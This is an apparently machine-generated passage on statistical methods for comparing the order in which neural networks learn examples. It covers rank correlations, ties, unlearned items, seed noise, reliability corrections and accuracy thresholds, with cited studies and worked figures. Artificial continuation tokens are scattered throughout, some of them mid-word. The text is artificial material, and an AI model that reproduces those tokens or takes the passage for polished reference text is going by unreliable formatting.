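Five items make ten pairs. Model 1 learns V and W before X, while model 2 learns X before either, so the models disagree on the order of two pairs and agree on the other eight. Kendall's τ is therefore (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. When there are no ties, the probability that the models agree on the order of a randomly chosen pair is (1 + τ)/2, which is 0.8 here.

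Rho is more sensitive than tau to items that move a long way, because it squares the differences in rank. If model 2 learned the items in the order W, V, X, Z, Y, two pairs would still be discordant and tau would still be 0.6, but rho would rise to 0.8 because no item would be more than one place off. If model 2 instead learned V last and the other four in model 1's order, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0. A rho from one study is therefore not comparable with a tau from another.

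Both coefficients depend only on the order of the learning times, so Z would have the same rank if model 2 had needed 8 million steps to learn it. Differences in overall speed don't affect them either, which is often useful because a large model may learn everything sooner than a small one but in the same order. Neither coefficient shows why the orders agree, and the agreement may come from a shared cause such as word frequency.

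### The earliest items

Rho and tau give the start of the order no special weight. Suppose two models learn 100 items in the same order, except that the second model learns items 11 to 20 before items 1 to 10. Rho is 0.99 and tau is 0.96, yet none of the first ten items the first model learns are among the first ten the second model learns.

If the early items matter most, a simple alternative is overlap, the fraction of one model's first *k* items that are also among the other's first *k*. For unrelated orders of *n* items, the expected overlap is *k*/*n*. With 100 items and *k* = 10, two unrelated orders share one early item on average, and the chance that they share four or more is below 1%.

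Overlap ignores the order within the first *k* items and everything that comes later. If two models learn the same ten items first and the other 90 in unrelated orders, the overlap is perfect but rho is only about 0.27. The result also depends on *k*, and ties can make it ambiguous. If 15 items tie at the first checkpoint, there is no definite first ten.

### Ties

Tied items get the average of the positions they occupy, as *Evaluation of Gene Association Methods for Coexpression Network Construction* describes. Three items that tie for second, third and fourth place all get rank 3. The short formula for rho doesn't apply when items tie, so researchers calculate the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

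For tau, the usual correction is tau-b, which shrinks the denominator to allow for tied pairs. If *N* is the total number of pairs, and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs that tie in each model,

τ_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂))

In the earlier table of right and wrong answers, seed 1 learned A first by mean correctness, with B, C and D tied, while seed 2 learned them in the order A, B, C, D. Of the six pairs, three are tied in seed 1 and the other three are concordant. Tau is therefore 3/6 = 0.5 without a correction for ties, and tau-b is 3/√(3 × 6) = 0.71. The 0.77 given earlier for the same data is rho.

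Neither coefficient depends on why two items tie. They may tie because the checkpoints are widely spaced, as with the 91 language-model tasks described earlier, or because the model learned neither item.

### Items that neither model learns

Suppose two models each learn the same 50 of 100 items, in unrelated orders, and never learn the other 50. To stay in the comparison, the unlearned items need a rank, and the obvious choice is to tie them for last place. This is standard in other fields too. *Censored data considerations and analytical approaches for salivary bioscience data* notes that Spearman's and Kendall's correlations give all censored values the same rank.

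The 100 items make 4,950 pairs:

| Kind of pair | Concordant | Discordant | Tied in both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items learned | about 612 | about 612 | 0 |
| One learned, one not | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither learned | 0 | 0 | 1,225 |

The pairs of learned items cancel out, as they should for unrelated orders. But every pair with one learned and one unlearned item is concordant, so

τ_b = 2,500/(4,950 − 1,225) = 0.67

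For rho, each unlearned item gets the average of positions 51 to 100, which is 75.5. The learned items have an average rank of 25.5, so each half lies 25 places on average from the overall mean of 50.5. This gap adds 100 × 25² = 62,500 to the sum that measures how the two lists vary together, and the order of the learned items adds about nothing. Each list's own variation is the same 62,500 plus 10,412.5 for the spread among its learned items, so

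ρ = 62,500/72,912.5 = 0.86

If the second model learned its 50 items in exactly the reverse order, rho would still be 0.71 and tau-b 0.34.

Hino, Kato and Emura (2026), in *A bivariate cure copula model with zero-inflated gamma frailty for right-censored data*, derived general formulas for this situation. They studied pairs of survival times in which some patients are cured and never have the event, and unlearned items correspond to cured patients. If two models fail on the same fraction *u* of a large set of items and learn all the rest, the formulas simplify to

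τ_b = (2*u* + (1 − *u*) τ_L)/(1 + *u*)

ρ = (3*u* + (1 − *u*)² ρ_L)/(1 + *u* + *u*²)

where τ_L and ρ_L are the correlations among the learned items. With half the items unlearned, the second formula gives ρ = 0.857 + 0.143 ρ_L. The order in which the models learned things can therefore move rho only between 0.71 and 1. The next table shows the values when the learned items are in unrelated orders.

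| Share of items that neither model learns | Tau-b | Rho |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.996 |

Breaking the ties doesn't solve the problem. If we put the 50 unlearned items in a separate random order for each model, rho is still about 0.75 and tau about 0.51. Some sorting programs leave tied items in the order they had in the data file. Rho then rises to 0.88 and tau to 0.75, partly because the tied items are in the same order for both models.

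### Leaving out the unlearned items

If we drop the 50 unlearned items, rho and tau both fall to about 0. That is correct for the order of the learned items, but it leaves out that both models learned the same 50 of the 100 items. Two models that each learned a random 50 would share only about 25.

This agreement could also reflect a shared order that training was too short to show. Suppose both models train for longer and learn the other 50 items too, again in unrelated orders. Over all 100 items, rho is 0.75 and tau is 0.51, because both models learned the same half first. Dropping the unlearned items from the shorter run would have given 0 for both measures. When two models both learn the easy items before the hard ones but differ in the order within each group, dropping the hard items removes most of the agreement.

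Dropping items can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose two models each learn 60 items, but only 40 of these are the same. If the models learn those 40 in the same order, rho is 1, even though each model learned 20 items that the other never did.

It is therefore better to report two numbers, one for how much the sets of learned items overlap and one for how closely the models agree on the order of the items both learned. In the 100-item example, the models share 50 of 50 learned items, and rho is 0.

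### Concordance with censored data

An unlearned item's learning time is censored, which means we know only that it is later than the end of training. Strictly speaking, the item therefore has no place in the order, not even last. Statisticians who study survival times have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They often use concordance measures, which count only pairs whose order is known in both lists. One version divides *C* − *D* by the number of such pairs.

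In the 100-item example, the order is known for every pair except the 1,225 in which neither item was learned. The result is 2,500/3,725, or 0.67, the same as tau-b. A concordance measure assigns no order among unlearned items, but it still counts the 2,500 pairs with one learned item, and it should, because both models learned that item first. It does not measure any agreement or disagreement that would have appeared if training had continued.

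Tests for censored data have a similar limit. Hutson and Yu (2026), in *A Permutation Test for a Modified Spearman's Rank Correlation Using Martingale-Residual Ranks*, give each item a score of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it was censored, then subtract the estimated cumulative risk of the event up to the item's event or censoring time. They rank these scores, correlate the ranks and compare the correlation with those they get after shuffling one list. In simulations with unrelated variables and about half the values censored, the new test wrongly found a relation close to 5% of the time, as a test at the usual 5% level should. An older concordance test did so less than 0.2% of the time, so it will also miss many real relations.

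Their theory assumes that censoring times vary randomly, whereas a training run ends at the same time for every item. All the unlearned items then get the same score, lower than any learned item's, and the statistic becomes Spearman's rho with the unlearned items tied for last place. In the 100-item example, the test would correctly find a strong relation between the learning times, but that relation has nothing to do with the order of the learned items.

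### The share of networks that are right

Hacohen and colleagues took a different approach in their 2020 paper, which popularized the claim that neural networks learn examples in a shared order. Instead of ranking the examples in each network, they trained many networks of the same design and calculated the share that classified each example correctly after *e* epochs:

share(*x*, *e*) = (number of networks right about *x* after *e* epochs)/*N*

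If all the networks were right about the same examples, the share of networks that are right would be 0 or 1 for every example. In a simulation of classifiers with the same accuracy as the real ones but with right answers on random examples, the shares cluster around the average accuracy. If 27 such classifiers were each 50% accurate, the chance that all 27 would be right about a given image would be about 1 in 134 million.

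The real networks looked very different. With 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the shares soon split into two peaks near 0 and 1. As training continued, images moved from the lower peak to the upper one, with few in between. Two peaks at a single epoch show only that the networks succeed and fail on the same images. The steady movement between peaks shows that the networks share a learning order, but it can't show the order of images that switch peaks between the same two measurements.

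Hacohen and colleagues found this pattern on every real dataset they tried, including a set of programming questions. It also appeared when networks trained on different data. The researchers split the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained a separate group of networks on each. The groups learned to classify the images in a shared test set in almost the same order.

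To compare designs, they gave each example an accessibility score, which is the share of networks that get it right, averaged over several lengths of training. Their main experiments used seven lengths, with new networks trained from scratch for each. An image that every network gets wrong after the three shortest lengths and right after the four longest scores 4/7. An image that four-sevenths of the networks get right at every length also scores 4/7, although the networks don't all learn it at the same time. The two peaks suggest that images of the second kind are uncommon.

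| Comparison | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50 networks and 13 others | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| Small convolutional network and VGG19 | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| Small convolutional network and VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |
| Small convolutional network and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| Small convolutional network and AdaBoost on another network's features | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

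These correlations are impressive, especially since AlexNet makes almost twice as many errors as ResNet-50. When Hacohen and colleagues compared the two designs at equal accuracy, both classified mostly the same images correctly, and ResNet-50 then learned more. But the correlations are between averages over groups of networks. Averaging removes most of the noise between runs, so two single networks would agree less. The scores also combine when an image is learned with whether it is learned at all. An image that neither design ever learns scores about 0 in both, which raises the correlation just as a tie for last place does.

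AdaBoost, which is not a neural network, combines simple classifiers one at a time, here up to 100 linear ones, so its accuracy also grows in stages. The low correlation of 0.35 suggests that the shared order doesn't come from the data alone. However, AdaBoost on pixels was much less accurate than the networks, and its scores apparently come from one model rather than an average over many, so noise may explain part of the difference.

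The shared order disappeared in three experiments:

- **Random labels.** The networks memorized the small-mammal images perfectly, but in different orders.
- **Striped patches.** The 12 classes differed in color and in the angle of the stripes, and some of them overlapped. The shares formed a single broad peak during training, although two peaks partly returned on the test images at the end.
- **Random noise from two overlapping distributions.** The shares looked much like those of the simulated independent classifiers.

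Hacohen and colleagues used kurtosis − skewness² − 1 to measure how clearly a distribution splits in two. The value is 0 for a perfect split and 2 for a bell curve. During training on the small mammals, it stayed at or below 0.22 with the true labels and at or above 1.07 with random labels.

### Agreement that accuracy forces

As networks become more accurate, they must eventually be right about the same examples, whatever order they learned them in. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, took this into account. Their measure of agreement at each epoch is strict:

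agreement = (images that all networks get right)/(images that at least one gets right)

They compared it with the lowest value that the networks' accuracy allows. If five networks each get 10% of images wrong, and no two of them ever miss the same image, at least one is wrong on 50% of images. All five must therefore be right on at least the other 50%. In general,

lower bound = 1 − (sum of the networks' error rates), or 0 if this is negative

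This bound is easy to beat, because it assumes that the networks avoid each other's errors as far as possible. Pliushch and colleagues therefore also calculated the agreement expected from independent networks, by multiplying their accuracies. For five equally accurate networks, the two baselines are:

| Accuracy of each network | Lower bound | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 3% |
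| 80% | 0% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 59% |
| 95% | 75% | 77% |

Agreement of 80% would be remarkable for networks with 50% accuracy but almost meaningless for networks with 95% accuracy. Pliushch and colleagues found that measured agreement was above both baselines, most clearly before accuracy leveled off. Networks of four different designs agreed about as much as several networks of the same design.

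They also found agreement among networks trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels, contrary to Hacohen and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Hacohen and colleagues looked for a split into two peaks, which requires nearly all the networks to agree about nearly every image. A slight tendency to memorize the same images first could raise agreement above the baselines without producing two peaks. The experiments also used different images and networks.

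Neither baseline accounts for differences in difficulty between images. Multiplying accuracies treats every image as equally hard, so agreement above that level may only show that some images are easier than others. If networks also learn the easy images first, that agreement is part of what a shared order means. But agreement about a few very easy and very hard images is a much weaker result than agreement about the whole order.

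### Very easy and very hard images

Meding and colleagues found that their 13 classifiers either all got an image right or all got it wrong on more than half of ImageNet's validation set. All 13 were right on 48.2% of images and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. The classifiers were variants of ResNet-18 that differed in seed, data order, learning rate, design and other settings. If errors were independent and all images equally hard, all 13 would be right on about 0.8% of images and all wrong on almost none. Meding and colleagues also tried assuming many easy images and gradually fewer hard ones, but this didn't match the data either, and only a distribution with many very easy and many very hard images would.

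The pattern held for 11 much more varied models, including a vision transformer and a model trained on images with captions. For these models, 46.0% of images were "trivial" and 11.5% were "impossible", leaving 42.5% on which the models could differ. People shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for networks 81% of the time.

To measure agreement between two networks, Meding and colleagues used error consistency, which is

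κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is 69% accurate, chance agreement is 0.69² + 0.31² = 0.57. The ResNet-18 variants had a κ of about 0.7 regardless of what had changed, so they agreed on about 87% of images. Changing the design reduced agreement barely more than random variation in the hardware's arithmetic did.

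When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ fell sharply, in many cases to nearly zero. They concluded that these images had hidden real differences between the models. This is probably right, but some of the fall was inevitable. With only two networks, removing every image on which they agree leaves only disagreements. The effect is weaker with 11 or 13 networks because, as Meding and colleagues point out, two networks can still agree about an image that a third gets wrong. A fairer test would use one group of networks to choose the images and another to measure agreement.

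These results concern which images networks get right at the end of training, but they also affect measures of learning order. An accuracy of 69% and a κ of 0.7 imply that two networks are both right on about 63% of images and both wrong on about 25%. If we date the images by stable correctness and tie the unlearned ones for last place, the general formulas of Hino and colleagues, which also allow for images that only one network learns, give a rho of about 0.46 and a tau-b of about 0.33 even if the learning times are otherwise unrelated.

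Which images count as unlearned also depends partly on chance. On average, 12.4% of a single network's answers switched between right and wrong from one epoch to the next.

### Comparing many kinds of network

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) used Spearman's rho to compare learning orders. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 in 142 ways, varying the design, seed, optimizer and length of training, and recorded the epoch from which each network always classified a given image correctly. The learning orders of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, agreed with each other much more than with those of fully connected networks, which have no such filters. Agreement was higher still among convolutional networks of the same type.

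They avoided a tie for last place among unlearned images by adding each image's average loss over training to its learning epoch. In a run of 100 epochs, an unlearned image gets 101 plus its average loss, so the order of the unlearned images depends on loss rather than learning time. Adding the loss can also reorder learned images. An image learned at epoch 40 with an average loss of 1.5 scores 41.5, so it comes after an image learned at epoch 41 with an average loss of 0.2, which scores 41.2.

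Wu and colleagues also compared learning epochs with other measures of difficulty. One was the c-score, which is based on how reliably networks classify an image when it is not in their training data.

| Measures | Rho |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 learning epoch and c-score | 0.80 |
| VGG-11 learning epoch and VGG-11 loss at epoch 10 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18 learning epoch and VGG-11 loss at epoch 10 | 0.63 |
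| ResNet-18 learning epoch and ResNet-18 loss at epoch 200 | 0.10 |

The last figure is probably so low because the network had memorized the training images by then. Its loss was close to zero on all of them, so the remaining differences in loss were a poor measure of difficulty.

Changing which images a network trains on first can change the order in which it learns them. Wu and colleagues started with a fifth of the images and added the rest only after most of training was over. Starting with the easiest fifth left the learning order largely unchanged, but starting with the hardest fifth made networks learn hard images sooner, and the resulting order agreed much less with the others. The high correlations between ordinary runs therefore depend partly on ordinary training showing every image equally often.

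### What the p-values test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if a null hypothesis is true. The usual null hypothesis for rho is that the two lists are independent. In the five-item example, 14 of the 120 possible orders give a rho of 0.7 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.12. With only five items, a rho of 0.7 is not enough to rule out chance.

With many items, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. For 50,000 images, any correlation above about 0.009 is significant at the 5% level. Hacohen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.05, with a p-value of at most 10⁻²⁰, for AdaBoost on another network's features. That correlation is almost certainly not exactly zero, but it is far too weak to call a shared order. The p-value calculation also assumes that images are independent, although networks often learn similar images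 together.

The p-values in these studies test quite different hypotheses:

| Study | Result | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Hacohen and colleagues | *p* ≤ 10⁻⁵⁰ between network designs | An image's score in one design is unrelated to its score in the other |
| Pliushch and colleagues | *p* < 0.001 for some properties of images | Agreement is unrelated, across epochs, to the average property of the images agreed on |
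| Meding and colleagues | *p* = 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the least accurate person | The person was guessing which image was easier |
| Hutson and Yu | *p* = 0.031 for 38 kidney patients | The times to a patient's two infections are unrelated |

The second of these needs particular care. Pliushch and colleagues, for example, found a correlation of 0.88 between agreement and the visual complexity of the images that all networks got right. But they calculated it over successive epochs of training, which are not independent, and any two quantities that both rise steadily will be strongly correlated. The networks also learned simpler images first in one collection of photographs but more complex ones first in ImageNet.

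None of these null hypotheses is specifically about the order of the items that both models learned. A shuffling test can address that order if it shuffles only those items. In the 100-item example, shuffling all 100 learning times in one model gives values of rho mostly between −0.2 and 0.2, so the observed 0.86 looks like very strong evidence of agreement. If we shuffle only the times of the 50 learned items and leave the others in last place, about 95% of the values fall between 0.82 and 0.90, so 0.86 is what we would expect from two models that learned those 50 items in unrelated orders.

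## Run-to-run noise and the effect of averaging

Two runs of the same network on the same data learn things in somewhat different orders if their seeds differ. This limits how closely the orders of two different models can agree, so a correlation between two models is hard to interpret without the correlation between two seeds of one model. Liu and colleagues, for example, found an average rank correlation of 0.50 between language models when they used a relative threshold. If two seeds of one of these models also correlated at 0.50, a different model would resemble it as closely as a second run does, whereas a correlation of 0.95 between seeds would mean that the models differ substantially in what they learn first.

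### Reliability and attenuation

The correlation between the same measurement on two runs that differ only in seed is the measurement's reliability. Suppose each item has a typical learning time, which is its average over all possible seeds, and each run adds some noise:

learning time in one run = typical learning time + noise

The reliability is then

*r* = signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance)

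where the signal variance measures how much typical learning times differ between items, and the noise variance measures how much one item's learning time differs between seeds. If both have a standard deviation of 3,000 steps, the reliability is 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5.

Noise in either model lowers the correlation between them. In 1904 Charles Spearman, after whom Spearman's rho is named, worked out by how much:

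observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*_A × *r*_B)

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the reliabilities of the two models' learning times, and the true correlation is the one between their typical learning times. This lowering is known as attenuation, and it can hide a shared order completely:

| Models | True correlation | Reliabilities | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.50 and 0.36 | 0.42 |
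| C and D | 0.6 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.54 |

Models A and B have exactly the same typical order, but they appear to agree less than C and D do.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with eight seeds and calculated two difficulty scores for each of the 50,000 training images. EL2N measures the size of the network's error early in training, here after 10 epochs. Dynamic uncertainty measures how much the probability of the right class fluctuates over training. The reliability was 0.58 for EL2N and 0.84 for dynamic uncertainty.

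When Li and Ni took EL2N from one run and dynamic uncertainty from another, the two scores correlated at 0.64. Correcting for noise raised this to 0.88, and the plain formula gave 0.89 to 0.98, depending on the seeds. The two scores therefore rank images in much the same way, although single runs make them look only moderately similar.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the noise in the two measurements is independent. Two scores from the same run break this assumption, because a quirk of that run can make an image look hard on both. On CIFAR-100, the errors of two such scores correlated at 0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation by 0.15.

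The formula also fails when a reliability is close to zero, because it divides by the reliabilities. Li and Ni repeated their comparison within each CIFAR-100 class, using about 500 images and two seeds. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation had an absolute value above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. One likely reason is that a network early in training can be good or bad at a whole class, which shifts all of that class's scores together. This lowers the estimated reliability but doesn't change the correlation between the scores.

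They suggest correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. In simulations with 500 items and reliabilities of 0.2, this cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 100 items, close to the 91 tasks used by Liu and colleagues, the method made no correction in 75% of cases. A study of that size therefore needs fairly reliable measurements before it can correct for noise.

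Unlearned items can inflate reliability just as they inflate the correlation between models. When comparing the two, researchers should therefore calculate both on the same items and treat ties the same way.

### Averages of several runs

Averaging each item's learning time over *N* runs leaves the signal variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by *N*. The reliability of the average follows from the Spearman–Brown formula:

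*r*_N = *Nr*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

| Reliability of one run | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.995 |

Toneva and colleagues report the figures needed to check this formula. They counted forgetting events for the CIFAR-10 training images with ten seeds, and the counts from two single seeds correlated at 0.892 on average. For totals over five seeds, which correlate exactly as averages do, the formula predicts

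5 × 0.892/(1 + 4 × 0.892) = 0.976

When they split the ten seeds into two groups of five, the totals correlated at 0.976.

This test is easier to pass than it seems, because both figures come from the same ten seeds. If every seed's counts have the same spread and every pair of seeds correlates equally, the formula follows from algebra alone, so the match mainly confirms that no seed was very unusual.

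Toneva and colleagues also trained networks from 100 random seeds and averaged the forgetting counts in 20 groups of five. The averages varied little for the least forgotten images, so five runs can reliably identify that group. But nearly a third of the images had no forgetting events in any of the original five runs, so the count can't rank them against one another.

Reliability depends on the measure, the dataset and the training procedure. Daga and Ramu's forgetting counts agreed much less between runs, probably because their runs were shorter and so had fewer forgetting events.

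### From averages back to single runs

We can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the reliability of one run from the correlation *R* between two averages of *N* runs:

*r* = *R*/(*N* − (*N* − 1)*R*)

Hacohen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the accessibility scores of two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks. This implies a correlation of 0.99/(13 − 12 × 0.99) = 0.88 between single runs. The estimate is rough because it is sensitive to the rounding of 0.99. A correlation of 0.985 would give 0.83, and one of 0.995 would give 0.94.

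The same reasoning applies to comparisons between designs. The averages over 27 ResNet-50 networks and 22 AlexNet networks correlated at 0.87. If single AlexNet runs are about as reliable as single ResNet-50 runs, noise lowers this figure by less than 1%, so the two designs do have somewhat different typical orders. Single runs of each would correlate at only about 0.77. The correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet is much closer to the maximum that noise would allow, about 0.99 with only six DenseNet networks.

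These estimates assume that the runs are independent and equally noisy. The formulas are for Pearson correlations, not rank correlations, although the two are usually close when the values have a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

### A typical order may describe no single run

High agreement between averages shows that a typical order exists, but single runs may follow it only loosely. Suppose the reliability of one run is 0.2, meaning that two single runs correlate at 0.2. Two averages of 50 runs each would then correlate at 0.93, but by the attenuation formula, either average would correlate with a new run at only √(0.93 × 0.2) = 0.43.

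The typical order can even be one that no run follows. Suppose half of all runs learn three items in one order and half learn them in the reverse order:

| Item | Step in half the runs | Step in the other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Q | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| R | 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Every run learns Q second, but Q comes last on average. Averages from two large groups of runs would match almost perfectly. Real runs might divide like this when a skill emerges with some seeds and not with others.

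Comparing averages over several runs is the right way to find out whether some examples are generally easier for a type of network, because averaging reduces noise. But to predict what the next run of an expensive model will learn first, a developer needs the correlation between single runs, or between an average and a new run.

### Forty runs of one classifier

Kwok and colleagues measured how much seeds change the ranking of individual images. In each of their 40 runs of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, they calculated eight scores for every CIFAR-10 training image:

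- average loss, average accuracy and average margin over the run, where the margin is the probability of the right class minus that of the likeliest wrong class
- the number of forgetting events and the date of stable correctness
- EL2N and the size of the gradient, both at epoch 20
- the variation during training in the gradient at the image's pixels

They also included two scores that other researchers had already published for the same images.

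Even averages over five runs ranked many images quite differently from one set of runs to another. The median change in rank was 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the score, or 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. The upper end of the 95% interval was 10% to 40% of the dataset, or 5,000 to 20,000 places. When Kwok and colleagues used the averages to divide the images into an easier half and a harder half, 5% to 20% of images changed halves.

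These changes can occur even when the correlation is high. For bell-shaped scores, two measurements with correlation *R* put a fraction arccos(*R*)/π of the items in different halves. At a correlation of 0.95, about 10% of images still change halves.

Easy images also change rank. On most scores, their values vary less from run to run than those of hard images, but they lie closer together, so a small change can move an image many places.

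Combining different scores doesn't remove this noise. The component described earlier, which accounts for about 85% of the variation in the averaged scores, gives almost equal weight to each score. When Kwok and colleagues used this component as a score, image ranks changed about as much between sets of runs as they did with a typical single score. Averaging over more runs would help, because the noise from different runs partly cancels out.

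### What a new score has to beat

The shared component makes it easy to overrate a new measure of difficulty. Even very different scores correlate above 0.6 after averaging, so a correlation of 0.65 between a new score and an established one is no evidence of a special connection between them. Kwok and colleagues argue that a low-compute substitute for a compute-intensive score must do clearly better than this baseline.

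Baldock and colleagues found that a network's predictions for images with a low prediction depth also tend to settle early in training. This could reflect a specific link between layers and training steps, or just that easy images score as easy on almost any measure. To support the specific link, depth and learning time would have to correlate more strongly with each other than either does with unrelated difficulty scores.

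Two designs can also rank images similarly overall but score individual images systematically differently. Kwok and colleagues trained 20 more runs for each of several variations on ResNet and VGG, including wider, narrower, deeper and shallower networks. They then tested whether each image's average score differed between two designs by more than the variation between runs would explain. For many images it did, and larger changes in design generally produced clearer differences.

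They then tried to tell ResNet-20 from VGG-16 using the scores of only eight images. They fitted a simple classifier to 20 runs and tested it on 20 others. With the eight images most sensitive to design, the classifier identified every test run correctly for most of the scores. With the eight least sensitive images, it did no better than chance. The most sensitive images were also visibly harder to recognize. Two designs can therefore produce closely matching difficulty scores overall but differ consistently on particular images.

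### Noise from the test itself

Some disagreement between seeds comes from testing rather than training. An image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it is given the same image, but a language model that samples its answers can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a small language model they trained by reinforcement learning on 1,023 mathematics problems.

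A problem counted as difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. The overlap between two sets of difficult problems was the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 32 attempts per problem, sets from different training seeds had an overlap of 0.751, and sets from testing a single checkpoint twice had an overlap of 0.798. If disagreement is one minus the overlap, repeating the test produced a disagreement of 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 between seeds.

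Sampling more answers from each checkpoint reduces this kind of noise with less compute than extra training runs. Chakma and colleagues estimated that the overlap between two tests would be 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts. These estimates depend on how many problems lie near the 10% cut-off, where most of the disagreement occurred.

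The way researchers combine runs also affects the result. An earlier study looked for "unlearnable" problems using a rule that excludes any problem on which the model earned no reward in at least one run. When Chakma and colleagues applied this rule to five runs, 74 problems remained. When they excluded only the problems with no reward in any of the five runs, 228 remained. Single runs left between 145 and 150.

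Requiring every run to pass a test becomes stricter with each added run, so it is not a form of averaging. As researchers add runs, the number of images that a network never forgets in any run can fall but not rise. The same is true of the number of words whose learning curves settle in every run, which Ficarra and colleagues required. Chakma and colleagues also compared two ways of using 128 attempts on one checkpoint. Pooling them all gave an overlap of 0.877 between repeated tests, while splitting them into four tests and requiring a problem to count as difficult in all four gave 0.791.

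### Repeated runs of language models

Large language models cost so much to train that few studies repeat a run. The Pythia runs of van der Wal and colleagues are an exception, although the largest model has only 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy was mostly very similar between seeds, even though agreement on individual answers was only moderate, as mentioned earlier. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two runs have learned the same items.

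That agreement peaked early in training, at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to its final level by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the models all began with the same wrong default answers. If so, the early peak reflects those defaults rather than shared learning, and a measure that also counts agreement on wrong answers would overstate how consistently the models learn.

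Unusual runs can also distort an average over a few seeds. In a study by van der Wal and colleagues, two of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. The study also sorted checkpoints into five stages using statistics of the weights. Even with the two unusual runs excluded, the 410-million-parameter model left the first stage at step 18,000 on average, plus or minus about 22,600. The 160-million-parameter model left it at step 2,000 with every seed. Consistent timing at one model size may therefore not predict consistent timing at another.

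A few cases can account for much of the variation between seeds. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three language models with different seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena in 96 configurations each. It converted accuracy into a learning score from 0 to 1 and took the difference between the highest and lowest scores among the seeds. The median difference was 0.020, but the mean was 0.061, and in a tenth of cases the difference was at least about 0.160. The score compresses differences near chance, so some of the cases with small differences may be ones that no seed learned.

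*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the learning orders of two single runs. Both models trained on the same synthetic task, but one saw ten levels of difficulty equally often and the other saw some levels much more often. Among the 5,955 held-out examples that both models learned during the measured period, the two orders correlated at 0.87. The comparison left out unlearned examples, so ties between them can't explain this correlation. But much of the agreement could come from both models learning the easy levels before the hard ones.

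The orders matched less closely for examples learned later, which Wang and colleagues attribute to variation between runs. The different data mixtures could also be responsible, and training with a second seed on the same mixture would help separate the two causes. If the orders from two seeds on the same mixture also correlated at 0.87, the mixture would have made no difference to the typical order. If they correlated at 0.97, the true correlation between the two mixtures would be about 0.90, and the mixture would have changed the order slightly.

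## Dating a skill by an accuracy threshold

A single right answer is weak evidence that a model has a skill such as adding numbers or forming plurals, so researchers usually test the model on a set of items at each checkpoint. They date the skill to the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a cut-off, such as 50%. Changing the test items, the prompt, the scoring rule or the cut-off can change this date, and can move one skill ahead of another in the learning order, even though the model stays the same.

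### Items and prompts

Suppose 60% of the problems in an addition test are easy and 40% are hard. A model solves all the easy ones from step 1,000 and all the hard ones from step 10,000. With a 50% cut-off, it counts as having learned addition at step 1,000, and with an 80% cut-off, at step 10,000. If only 40% of the problems were easy, both cut-offs would give step 10,000.

A model that has only learned to continue text needs a prompt that shows it what the task is. Researchers often put a few solved examples before the question, such as "cat → cats, dog → dogs, child →". The model has to work out the task from the examples and then form the plural. If it can't use examples yet, it will fail however well it knows plurals, and the test will date its ability to use examples instead. Many skills tested in this format might then seem to appear together.

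*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends several checks before anyone claims that an ability appeared suddenly. They include using a graded score, looking at easy and hard items separately, varying the prompts and removing the solved examples. These checks are just as useful for determining when a network learned a skill.

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tested whether a change in the geometry of the model's activations came before each skill. It dated a skill to when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for at least three checkpoints, then repeated the test with cut-offs from 30% to 70% and windows of 3, 5 and 10 checkpoints. For hard tasks, the change came first under every setting. For easy tasks, the order depended on the cut-off, because a lower one sometimes dated the skill to before the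 change.

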